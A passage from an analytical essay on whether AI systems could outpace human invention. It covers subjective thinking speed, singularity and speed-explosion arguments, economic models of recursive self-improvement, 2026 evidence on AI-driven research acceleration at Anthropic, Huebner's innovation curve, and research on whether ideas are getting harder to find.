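A machine can also be paused, and because subjective time counts only thinking, a program paused for a year goes through none. The only difference when it resumes is whatever has changed in the meantime. An ordinary chatbot already works this way. It does no thinking about a conversation while the user types, so the user's delay has no subjective length, and the provider can use the hardware to answer someone else. Waiting would be a problem only for a machine that had to keep running, or whose owner was losing money while the answer was late.

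### If the ratio is 100

At a ratio of 100, people look much less like plants. A five-second question takes about eight subjective minutes to hear, and a reply that takes an hour arrives after about four subjective days. People ran businesses and scientific collaborations by post for centuries with roughly this kind of delay. The 67-millisecond signal to the far side of the Earth would take less than seven subjective seconds.

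Supervising a fast mind would be harder than talking with it. If a person met it once a week, it would experience 700 days, or nearly two years, between meetings. Even with daily meetings, it would work alone for 100 subjective days at a time. It could do a lot of misguided work in that time, so its supervisor would want it to stop at agreed points and wait, which it could do without hardship.

The translation of Bun, with its ratio of about 33, was closer to this than to the picture of people as plants, because Sumner could keep up well enough to guide it. But that ratio came from many copies working in parallel, none of which was a fast mind in Bostrom's or Hanson's sense.

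A ratio of 100 would still transform the thinking part of invention, since the mind would do a century of human thinking every year. Where a project also needs long physical tests, raising the ratio from 100 to a million saves very little extra time. Suppose a new battery takes a year of human thinking followed by six months of tests. The thinking takes 3.65 days at a ratio of 100 and 32 seconds at a million, so the battery is ready in about six months either way.

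## Whether faster thinking leads to runaway progress

Faster thinking would speed up invention only once unless the machines also helped to build better machines. The singularity hypothesis is that this feedback loop would lead to runaway progress. I. J. Good, Vernor Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil put forward its best-known versions, and they disagreed about how much speed matters.

### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

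Good's version is about ability rather than speed. In 1965 he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better ones, and Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Machines would still improve if each generation took thirty years to design the next, but people would have decades to respond.

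Each improvement could also be smaller than the one before. Gains of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on never add up to more than 2. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy makes this objection in a series of blog posts on the singularity. It uses the example of chess, where extra computing power brings diminishing returns, and calls it "very plausible" that machine design works the same way. But chess ratings are logarithmic, with every 400 points multiplying a player's odds of winning by about ten. If a program gains 50 points with every doubling of computing power, its rating shows diminishing returns when measured against computing power, but not against the logarithm of computing power. Intelligence has no agreed unit, so it is hard to say whether the returns to improving it diminish.

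Vinge gave speed a larger role in his 1993 essay *Technological Singularity*. Most animals adapt no faster than natural selection, which tests each change on living creatures. People can imagine the results of an action before trying it, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that machines able to run such simulations at much higher speeds would change the world as radically as human thought did. This works best where the simulation is accurate. A simulation of a battery, for example, is only as reliable as the chemistry it is based on.

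Vinge didn't think speed alone was enough for the singularity. He considered greater-than-human intelligence its essence, and called a mind that was merely faster than a human one "weak superhumanity". Without greater-than-human intelligence, he expected "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". Two of his four routes to the singularity would make people themselves more intelligent, one by linking them more closely to computers and the other by improving the brain biologically. He said he would be surprised if the singularity happened before 2005 or after 2030. If he was wrong, he expected hardware performance to start to level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work needed to improve it further.

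Kurzweil argued from historical trends that each technology helps people create the next, so progress grows exponentially. He called this the law of accelerating returns and set it out in a 2001 essay and in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He estimated that the rate of progress doubled every decade, which would multiply it by about a thousand in a century. This growth can begin without machines that think faster than people, because it only requires people with better tools.

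Because this growth is exponential, Kurzweil's singularity is not a singularity in the mathematical sense. He chose 2045 because he expected the machine intelligence created that year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he was writing. Genewein and colleagues note that people now commonly use "singularity" for any very rapid take-off in artificial intelligence.

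### The speed explosion

A speed explosion has a mathematical singularity even without any gain in intelligence. Genewein and colleagues credit the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff with first discussing this kind of growth in self-improving machines, in 1985. Eliezer Yudkowsky, later known for his warnings about artificial intelligence, popularised a simple version in 1996, and the philosopher David Chalmers analysed it in 2010.

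Suppose researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. The researchers are programs, so they move to the new computers and think twice as fast. The next doubling takes another two subjective years, but only one year passes outside. This is the runaway pattern in which every doubling takes half as long as the last, and the total is

2 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 4 years.

Most of the gain comes at the very end. After ten doublings, the computers are 1,024 times faster than at the start and about 34 hours remain. After twenty, they are about a million times faster and two minutes remain.

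Chalmers pointed out that speed and intelligence could each explode without the other, but would work well together. He imagined a machine that took two subjective years to produce a successor twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. After twenty rounds, the newest machine would be nearly seven times as intelligent as the first, if intelligence can be multiplied like this.

The four-year total depends on several premises:

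- Programs can do all the work of designing faster computers.
- Each doubling takes the same amount of thinking as the one before.
- The researchers' programs speed up as much as the computers do.
- No part of a round takes a fixed time, as building a chip factory might.
- The doublings don't run into a physical limit.

A physical limit on machine speed would weaken the case for runaway progress the least. It would rule out infinite speed, but if it came after twenty doublings, the machines would already be about a million times faster. Steps that take a fixed time, however fast the machines think, would weaken the case much more, because no round of improvement could be shorter than those steps.

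The explosion can still happen if each doubling requires more thinking than the last. If each requires one and a half times as much, the rounds take 2 years, 1.5 years, 1.125 years and so on, adding up to eight years instead of four. If each requires twice as much, every round lasts two years and growth is only exponential. If each requires three times as much, the rounds get longer. The explosion therefore happens only if the thinking required per doubling grows more slowly than the speed of the thinkers.

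The history of computing looks more like exponential growth. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grew about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, doubling roughly every 20 months. Engineers used each generation of computers to help design the next, yet the doubling time didn't keep shrinking. But people still did much of the thinking, at human speed, so we can't tell from this history what would happen if programs did all of it.

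### The growth condition

Economists have a more general way to work out when progress runs away. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. With a constant added to set the units, it is

dA/dt = c × R^λ × A^(1−β).

A is the level of technology, and dA/dt is how much it rises per year. For artificial intelligence, Cunningham and colleagues measure A by algorithmic efficiency, so if A doubles, developers need half as much computing power to train an equally capable model. R is research effort, and c is the constant.

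The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort speeds up progress. If λ is 1, twice the effort produces twice the progress. If it is 0.5, doubling the progress takes four times the effort, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly further advances get harder. If β is 0, a team of constant size raises A by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, the team adds the same amount every year, so the percentage increase shrinks.

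Now suppose machines do all the research and their total effort is proportional to A. Replacing R with A, and letting c absorb the proportion, gives a yearly growth rate of

c × A^(λ−β).

If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises as A rises, and A becomes infinite in a finite time. If λ equals β, growth is exponential. If λ is less than β, the growth rate falls as A rises.

Take two technologies that both start at A = 1 and grow at 20% a year, so c is 0.2. In one, λ is 1 and β is 0.5. The solution is

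A = 1 / (1 − t/10)²,

where t is the time in years. This technology is 4 times its original level after five years and 100 times after nine, when it is growing at a rate of 200% a year. The formula has no finite value at year ten.

In the other technology, λ is 0.5 and β is 1, and the solution is

A = (1 + t/10)².

It takes ten years to reach 4 and 90 years to reach 100. By then its growth rate has fallen to 2% a year, and the rate keeps falling but never reaches zero.

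The value of λ depends partly on whether the extra effort comes from faster researchers or from more of them. A thousand copies of a program may all try the same idea, whereas a single program that thinks a thousand times faster can learn from each attempt before making the next. If its experiments also ran a thousand times faster, it would make a thousand times as much progress in a year, so λ would be 1. The four-year speed explosion is the case where λ is 1 and β is 0. The translation of Bun relied on many copies working at once, and a λ below 1 is more realistic for research organised that way.

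### How strong the loop is now

In reality, research effort need not rise in proportion to A, so Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the loop by multiplying three quantities. If the product is more than 1, progress keeps accelerating even when human labour and computing power stay the same, which they call self-sustaining acceleration.

One of the three is λ divided by β, which they call the return to research. Algorithmic efficiency, the number of staff and the computing power for experiments have each roughly tripled every year. If tripling the effort each year triples efficiency, the return is about 1.

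Another factor is how much a more efficient algorithm improves the resulting model. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many tests.

The remaining quantity is how much a better model raises research productivity. Given the other two, acceleration would sustain itself only if each point on the index raised productivity by at least 15%.

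Cunningham and colleagues have almost no direct evidence on this, but they roughly estimate that each one-point increase in a model's score makes engineers 9% more productive. They start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it wasn't clear that artificial intelligence made engineers more productive at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in a more recent survey, Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points compounds to 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably exaggerated, and the gain would have had to be roughly tenfold to reach the threshold.

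They also think the loop is getting stronger. In a note for METR (2026), Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill wrote that they could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".

Such an acceleration could still be temporary. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and machines learn to improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need no computing power at all, the total would only halve. Cunningham and colleagues call a burst of progress that runs out in this way a growth spurt.

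Acceleration might also be limited to tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as making code run faster. AI systems could then get much better at improving AI without getting much better at designing batteries. The argument that machines can outpace human innovation holds only if the gains spread beyond AI research.

A feedback loop too weak to cause runaway progress can still make progress much faster. Suppose that growing numbers of people and chips would produce one unit of progress a year by themselves, and that each unit speeds up research enough to produce another half unit. That half unit leads to a quarter, and so on, for a total of two units a year. A loop with a strength of one half therefore eventually doubles the pace of progress, and the pace then holds steady. More generally, a loop of strength r multiplies the pace by 1/(1 − r), so the pace rises fivefold at a strength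 of 0.8 and tenfold at 0.9. At a strength of 1, the pace never levels off.

### Whether AI development is speeding up

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared straight-line and hyperbolic trends on four measures of progress by testing how well each trend predicted held-back data. Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. A new method can speed up progress without any feedback loop, so the finding is weak evidence that machines were driving the acceleration.

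Measured progress also depended on the index used. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reported in May that outside estimates put Claude Mythos, a new Anthropic model, on the existing trend of Epoch's index. On Anthropic's own version of the index, Mythos represented about six months of progress in two months. Todd's best guess was that the results differed because Anthropic's version contains more coding tasks. These tasks may be more relevant to whether machines can improve machines, but less relevant to innovation in general.

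Anthropic said in August that artificial intelligence was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same document, where its central estimate was just under 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's account of the model's tests and risks, again found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to artificial intelligence. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts the card's estimate at a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. The same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that artificial intelligence was increasingly building its own next generation, and he called on the industry to slow down. His emphasis was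 very different from the card's, but the two are compatible, because a feedback loop can be worth worrying about before it has doubled the pace, especially if it is getting stronger.

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which researchers spent eleven weeks interviewing Anthropic's staff and studying internal data, including the scores of unreleased models. They concluded that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. On Anthropic's index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause, and guessed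 that artificial intelligence accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

If so, METR and Anthropic disagree less than they seem to. Four-fifths of the increase from 1 to 1.9 is about 0.7, so artificial intelligence alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level, which is still less than double.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence its researchers found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the decision in a statement reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that revealing the causes of the speed-up would risk giving others a roadmap for going faster, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

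The result also depends on how METR calculates it. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also urged caution because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and because progress may have been unusually slow in the years used for comparison.

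The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports a much higher figure from informal polls of Anthropic's staff, in which those using its most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because people who work faster individually don't necessarily speed up the whole company. If the staff were even roughly right, most of what limits progress must be outside the tasks they were speeding up.

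### A faster pace or a runaway

The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimated before METR published its assessment that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. By the formula for weak loops, that implies a strength between 0.1 and 0.2, which would raise the pace by 11% to 25%. METR's estimate that artificial intelligence has raised the pace about 1.7 times implies a strength of about 0.4. Using the figure of 1.4 for all developers, and attributing the same share to artificial intelligence, gives about 0.24. These conversions are rough because they assume that the loop's strength is constant and that the pace has had time to settle. But they suggest that Naam's estimate was too low for Anthropic, and that the loop was still well short of sustaining itself.

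Naam's other evidence comes from OpenAI's records of its models' work on real research tasks. The models succeeded without human help on 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Their 80% time horizon was about 15 minutes over the first seven months of 2026, and July was no better than the average. Claude Mythos Preview's 80% time horizon on METR's coding tasks was three hours. Naam concludes that real research is much harder for machines than the tests suggest.

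The tasks differ, as he acknowledges, so the gap doesn't measure how much the tests exaggerate. Researchers may also give better models harder tasks, which would hide some of the improvement. Machines can also speed up research a good deal while people still help them, and METR's results suggest they already have.

Others expect the loop to strengthen quickly. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who says that machines already work about ten times faster than people and can also work nights and weekends. He therefore estimates that an automated researcher would do roughly 50 times as much work in a week as a human one. He expects AI research to follow mathematics, where machines improved rapidly because they could practise on problems whose answers are easy to check. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas are more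 sceptical, because each step of progress has required more resources than the last and ideas in the field are probably getting harder to find.

A doubling of the pace could mean that a weak feedback loop is settling at a higher speed, or that a loop still gaining strength is at an early stage. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion. If the pace kept rising after the numbers of researchers and chips stopped growing, that would be stronger evidence of runaway progress. No company has tested this by halting that growth, and competition gives companies little reason to do so.

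### S-shaped curves

The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis objects to extrapolating such trends at all. He argues that growth which looks exponential is usually the early part of an S-shaped curve. The standard version is the logistic curve,

dx/dt = kx(1 − x/M),

where x is the quantity that grows, k is its initial growth rate and M is its ceiling. While x is small, the term in brackets is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. As x approaches M, the term falls towards zero and growth stops.

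Suppose a quantity starts at 1, has a ceiling of 1,000 and would double every two years without it. After ten years it has reached 31, compared with 32 for pure exponential growth, so ten years of data would give almost no warning of the ceiling. After twenty years it has reached about 506 instead of 1,024, and after thirty, 970 instead of nearly 33,000.

In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), Modis fitted exponential and logistic curves to thirteen lists of milestones in the history of the universe, life and technology. He preferred the logistic curve and concluded that the rate of change had already peaked. But people who compile such lists know more about recent history and may include too many recent milestones. Modis also inferred that the universe was about halfway through its life, though lists of milestones are weak evidence for that.

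His general point doesn't depend on those lists. Genewein and colleagues likewise expect that in any finite system, obstacles will slow runaway growth long before it reaches a singularity, although nobody knows when this will happen to artificial intelligence. A ceiling rules out infinite progress, but it may be high enough for machines to far outpace human inventors. People might adapt if progress levelled off at twice today's pace, but they would struggle to distinguish a thousand times today's pace from a singularity.

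Kurzweil accepted that individual technologies follow S-shaped curves, but he argued that a new technology takes over when an old one reaches its limit, so the overall trend continues. In computing, vacuum tubes replaced relays, transistors replaced vacuum tubes, and integrated circuits replaced separate transistors.

The economist Robin Hanson found a similar pattern over a much longer period. According to Pueyo's summary in *The Dawn of Magic*, the length of DNA doubled every 400 million years, and brain size later doubled every 35 million. The number of early humans and their relatives doubled every 250,000 years, the number of farmers about every 1,000, and the industrial economy about every 20. The sequence switches from DNA to brains to populations to economic output, and a different choice of quantities might produce a different pattern. Even if the pattern is real, past replacements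 don't guarantee that another will arrive when the current technology reaches its limits.

Computer chips are a good test of Kurzweil's reply because their clock speed has already levelled off. Desktop processors passed three gigahertz in 2002, and twenty years later the fastest ran at only about twice that speed. Over the same period, at a growth rate of 1.5 times a year, computing power per dollar would have risen more than 3,000-fold, largely because engineers fitted more circuits onto each chip and ran them in parallel. Clock speed therefore showed the levelling-off that Vinge had named as a sign against the singularity, but computing power as a whole did not.

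A new curve did take over, as Kurzweil would have expected, but it increased throughput far more than speed. This does little to support the four-year speed explosion, which requires each researcher to think twice as fast after every round. The growth condition is easier to meet because extra copies also count as research effort. But λ falls as the copies duplicate more of one another's work, which makes it harder for λ to exceed β.

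## Whether invention is passing from people to machines

Machines would have to do research themselves, including coming up with ideas, to drive runaway progress. John Smart claimed in 2005 that they were already taking over this work. He was responding to Jonathan Huebner, whose graphs seemed to show innovation coming to an end.

### Huebner's curve

Huebner used a 2004 reference book, *The History of Science and Technology* by Bryan Bunch and Alexander Hellemans, which lists 8,583 important events. He took the 7,198 since the end of the Dark Ages and divided each year's count by the world's population. The rate peaked in the nineteenth century and then declined throughout the twentieth, even though people were better educated and had computers by the end of that century.

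He reasoned that if technology had no limit, each invention would give people more to work with, so the rate of invention should rise exponentially. If there were a limit, the rate should rise until people were about halfway to it and then fall towards zero, in a bell curve. He meant an economic limit rather than a physical one. For example, a canal across the United States from the Pacific to the Atlantic is physically possible but would never earn back its cost.

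The formula he fitted to the years 1453 to 2003 is

r = 15.11 × P^0.3078 × exp(−0.00001732 × [P^0.3078 × (t − 1832)]²),

where r is the number of important developments per billion people per year, P is the world's population in billions and t is the year. If P never changed, this would be an ordinary bell curve centred on 1832. Population growth moves the peak to 1873. By 2024 the curve falls below three developments per billion people, which was the best rate of the Dark Ages.

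Huebner multiplied the rate by the population and added up every year, past and future, to estimate the total amount of technology that people will ever develop. He calculated that they had reached 85% of it by 2004 and would reach 90% in 2018 and 95% in 2038. Taken literally, this left about 1,300 important developments to come after 2004.

But the number of innovations kept rising long after the rate per person began to fall. Huebner's formula gives about 16 developments per billion people in 1873 and 5 in 2004, or about 21 and 34 developments in total. The yearly total peaks at about 41 around 1980, more than a century after the rate does. Huebner acknowledged that the twentieth century produced more innovations than the nineteenth.

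Modis (2005), in *Discussion of Huebner Article*, interpreted Huebner's paper as being about innovators becoming a smaller share of the world's population. That could happen without anyone becoming less inventive, if the population grew fastest in countries where few people had the money or training to develop new technology. Huebner recognised this problem, and his graph of patents in the United States avoids it.

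The 85% figure depends more on the choice of curve than on the data. The area under a bell curve is finite, so fitting one always produces a limit. Huebner compared the bell curve only with exponential growth. A rate that fell for a century and then settled at five developments per billion people would look much the same up to 2004 and imply no limit.

Ray Kurzweil told Adler that the list Huebner used was arbitrary and had no basis as a measure of innovation. But other lists show a similar pattern. The Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* reports that Woodley (2012) found a correlation of 0.865 between Huebner's numbers and those in Charles Murray's book *Human Accomplishment*. Gwern's *Scientific stagnation* reports that Murray also found that the sciences were most productive per head in the late 1800s.

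So the nineteenth-century peak is probably not a quirk of one book. But historians may share habits, such as recording the founding of a field and passing over what followed. Recent work is also harder to judge, so Murray left out everything after 1950. His data can't confirm that the decline continued to the end of the twentieth century.

The list includes 37 events involving space shuttle missions between 1981 and 2003. Huebner argued that the later missions were only marginal improvements on the first, so the true decline was even steeper than his graph showed. But the number of shuttle entries may equally mean that the compilers recorded what made the news and left out advances that didn't.

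### Smart's reply

Huebner's patent graph peaks in 1916, and its last point is an average for the 1990s. Bailey (2005), in *Creative Accounting*, notes that the rate had halved by 1985 but was back to 75% of its peak by 1999. Smart looked up newer figures and found that it had reached 95%, according to his review, as quoted by a commenter in the discussion stbalbach started. Brookings' *Patenting Prosperity* (2016) reports that US inventors were patenting at the highest rate since the Industrial Revolution.

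The patent rate has recovered and passed its old peak, so it no longer fits a bell curve or supports Huebner's limit. The rise doesn't prove that Americans became more inventive, because patent law also changed a lot over the period, as the Adam Smith Institute points out. In 1982, for example, Congress created a specialised appeals court that proved friendlier to patent holders, which gave companies more reason to apply.

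Smart also replied that historians could no longer see where innovation was happening. He accepted Huebner's findings but thought that progress had moved "under the hood". A modern car depends on a great deal of computation in its design, supply chain and manufacture, and Smart told Adler that people no longer saw these computations as innovations. Bailey similarly points out that a historian might list the automobile once, although a Toyota Prius contains very different technology from a Model T.

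Huebner told Adler that it made no difference whether an advance came from people or machines, and that one which historians of technology didn't notice was "probably a minor event".

He may be right about most single events, but technology also improves in steps too small to list. If engineers double the number of circuits on a chip every two years, they multiply it about a thousandfold in twenty years without any single step a historian would have to record. Eric Drexler, an early theorist of nanotechnology, suggested to Adler that researchers track capabilities directly, such as the speed of transport or the cost of computation. He said that some had grown exponentially and others hadn't. Airliners, for example, fly no faster than they did in the 1960s, while computation has become much cheaper. Tracking capabilities avoids having to decide which events are important, but researchers would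 still need a way to combine planes and computers into one measure.

Innovation could have moved into computers, as Smart claimed, without computers initiating it. In 2005 engineers still decided what sort of car to design and came up with most of the ideas, while machines did the calculations. By the definition used here, humans initiated that innovation, with a lot of help from machines.

There were a few exceptions. In 2006 NASA launched three small satellites carrying an antenna shaped like a bent paper clip. A program had evolved the shape by generating variations, simulating how well each worked and keeping the best. Engineers had set the problem, but the program produced the central idea, so the antenna counts as technology-initiated. Such cases were too rare in 2006 to explain a decline that Huebner dated from 1873.

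Huebner allowed for something like Smart's view. Near the end of his paper, he suggested that people might be reaching the limits of the human brain rather than of technology, and he listed artificial intelligence among the inventions that might raise the rate of innovation again. If he was right about the brain, his curve describes only what people can do unaided, not how much technology remains for machines to develop.

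### Whether ideas are getting harder to find

Economists have since found stronger evidence that research is getting harder for people. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues, 2020) measured research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. The number of circuits on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but each doubling came to need more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the whole US economy, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while growth had slowed. Research productivity had therefore fallen by a factor of 41, or about 5% a year, halving roughly every 14 years.

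Webster (2017), responding to an early version of the paper, urged readers to take its message seriously but not simplistically. One reason for caution is that the paper measures output as percentage growth. By this measure, a team that adds the same amount to a technology every year becomes less productive, because that amount is a shrinking percentage of a growing total.

The economist Benjamin Jones's figures, which Gwern quotes, show how much it matters whether growth is measured in percentage or absolute terms. The number of US workers producing new knowledge rose about 19-fold during the twentieth century, while productivity grew at a steady 1.8% a year. Each worker's contribution to percentage growth therefore fell to about a nineteenth of its earlier level. But the economy became six times as productive, so each percentage point was worth six times as much by the end of the century.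 In absolute terms, each worker's contribution fell to about 30% of its 1900 level, while the total contribution of all the workers rose sixfold.

Under the growth condition, fully automated research runs away only if its return, λ divided by β, is greater than 1. Bloom and colleagues' estimates imply a return of about 5 for chips and about a third for the US economy. Cunningham and colleagues estimated a return of about 1 for artificial intelligence algorithms. These numbers come from human research, and machines might do better or worse. Still, they suggest that progress could run away in computing but change much less in the rest of the economy.

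Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk (2023) reached an even gloomier conclusion in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*. They wanted to know whether new work replaced what came before it or built on it, so they looked at how later work cited it. For each patent or paper, they calculated

D = (a − b) / (a + b + c),

where a is the number of later works that cite it but none of the earlier works it cites, b is the number that cite both, and c is the number that cite only the earlier works. A score of 1 means that later inventors ignored everything before the patent, and −1 means that they always cited it along with its predecessors. If six later patents cite only the new one, two cite both and two cite only the earlier ones, the score is 0.4.

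Park and colleagues applied this measure to 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. Average scores fell by more than 90% for papers between 1945 and 2010 and by about 80% to 90% for patents between 1980 and 2010. But the number of highly disruptive works stayed roughly constant. People were apparently producing about as many breakthroughs as before and much more ordinary work.

Much of the decline may come from faulty records. *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst and colleagues, 2024) points out that when a database has no references for a work, a single later citation gives that work the highest possible score, because there are no predecessors to cite and b and c are both zero. Older records lack references more often, so old work looks more disruptive than it was. When Holst and colleagues removed these records, most of the decline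 disappeared. Park and colleagues replied that the decline remains when they allow for missing references.

The patent data have a similar problem, because the database that Park and colleagues used leaves out references to patents granted before 1976. Jeffrey Macher and colleagues (2024) found a much weaker decline after correcting for this. Because the disruption scores depend so much on how researchers treat missing data, they add little to what Bloom and colleagues found.

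Whether machines would face the same difficulty depends on its cause. One explanation, which economists call fishing out, is that people discover the easy ideas first. If so, machines would also find the remaining ideas harder to discover.

Benjamin Jones proposed another explanation, the burden of knowledge. Each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. According to his estimates, the great innovators of the early twentieth century began active research at about 23, and those at the end of the century at about 31. Inventors also became more specialised, and the size of the teams behind patents grew by more than 10% a decade. Physics is a useful test because quantum mechanics made much of the older knowledge less relevant. The proportion of prize-winning physicists who had done their best work by the age of 30 rose to a peak of 31% in 1923, then fell as the new theory added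 to what physicists had to learn.

The burden of knowledge is much lighter for machines. Every human physicist has to spend years learning physics, but a company can train a model on it once and run thousands of copies. Machines would therefore have an advantage even if they were no faster than people. Both explanations are probably partly right, and nobody has worked out how much each contributes.

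Gwern considers diminishing returns one of the most plausible reasons a singularity might never happen. He adds that full artificial intelligence may follow its own S-shaped curve, which could begin after human research has flattened out.

### Problems, ideas and execution

To create a new technology, somebody has to choose a problem, find an idea that might solve it, and carry the idea out by writing the code, running the experiment or building the prototype. Machines might take over all of that last step without starting any inventions themselves.

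Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how engineers' work at the company changes as they gain experience. A new employee might fix an export button that someone else has reported broken. A more experienced one might be asked to find out why a network slows down, and would decide how to investigate. The most senior people decide what the team should build next. Anthropic says that Claude can already match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but still falls far short of them at choosing goals.

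Problems also contain smaller problems, which makes it hard to say who chose one. If an inventor asks a machine for a better battery, the machine may find that one of the salts in the electrolyte, the material that carries charge between the two ends of the cell, breaks down at high voltage. It may then start looking for a replacement. The machine chose to work on the salt, so if the new salt counts as an innovation in its own right, the machine supplied both the problem and the central idea. If only the battery counts, the inventor supplied the problem.

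The translation of Bun is an easier case. Copies of Claude carried out nearly all of it, but Sumner chose the project and helped work out the translation rules.

### What machines initiated in 2026

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is the most detailed attempt to measure how much of its research a company has handed over to artificial intelligence (AI). Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that the index rates different kinds of research and development work from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, Claude does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, where Anthropic says that Claude "leads", Claude completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

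In August 2026, 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development was at AL4, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above. None of the areas the company measured had reached AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes AL5 as the level at which a system would identify the problem and develop, test and deploy the solution without human involvement.

"Leads" overstates Claude's role in AL4 work, because a project leader usually helps decide what the project is, and here a person writes the prompt. Claude may still supply the central idea, in which case the result would count as technology-initiated. The index doesn't measure how often this happens, because it rates how much of a task Claude completes rather than where the idea came from. The share of AI research that machines initiated in August could therefore be well below or well above 26%.

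In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary calls the figures the clearest indication yet that artificial intelligence can help speed up the development of future models. They are better evidence of who does the work than of how fast it gets done. A company would report the same figures if it gave a quarter of its work to a machine that was no faster than its staff.

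The measurement is also new. Anthropic built it from internal records, including messages on the workplace chat service Slack. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges there is no standard method for such measurements and that using artificial intelligence to evaluate its own work is risky. Records do avoid some of the problems with surveys. METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's February risk report criticised the size of the staff survey and the way its questions were framed. Moderate errors in the ratings wouldn't erase the rise from under 1% to 26%.

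Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions with the company's programming tool between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, the user made most decisions about what to do, and Claude made most decisions about how to do it. Users who knew more about their field got more work out of Claude for each instruction. People might therefore have good reason to stay involved in choosing problems even when they no longer write code.

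OpenAI describes much the same division. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company announced an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but added that "people still set our research priorities". Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that a person had to step in at some point in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

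The boundary may be moving. Part of a researcher's judgement is knowing what to try next, and gentic.news reports Anthropic's figures showing that Anthropic's best model picked a better next step than the person had 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Anthropic's own researchers designed the test, and choosing a next step is a much smaller decision than choosing a project. But if models keep improving at small choices, people could reasonably trust them with larger ones.

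Machines have made the clearest progress in finding ideas for problems that someone else has set. In *Claude accelerates protein design*, Anthropic reports that Claude matched or outperformed leading human experts at designing protein binders, which are proteins that attach to a chosen target. Many drugs work by attaching to a protein in the body, so a good binder can be the starting point for a medicine. Anthropic set the task, and Claude supplied the designs. By the lopsided definition, a drug based on one of these designs would be technology-initiated, although people would first have to test it on patients.

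Mathematics has the longest record of such attempts. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a website listing the more than a thousand problems left by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996. In October 2025, people at OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten that the site listed as open. Bloom pointed out that the model had found published solutions he hadn't known about. Finding them was useful, but the ideas came from the people who had published them.

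A better example followed in January 2026, when GPT-5.2 and Aristotle, a system that writes proofs a computer can check, solved problem 728 with little human help. The mathematician Terence Tao considered it a milestone because nobody could find the result in earlier work, though he noted that similar results had been proved by similar methods. The problem itself still came from people, since Erdős posed it and people on the website had to work out what he meant by his ambiguous original wording.

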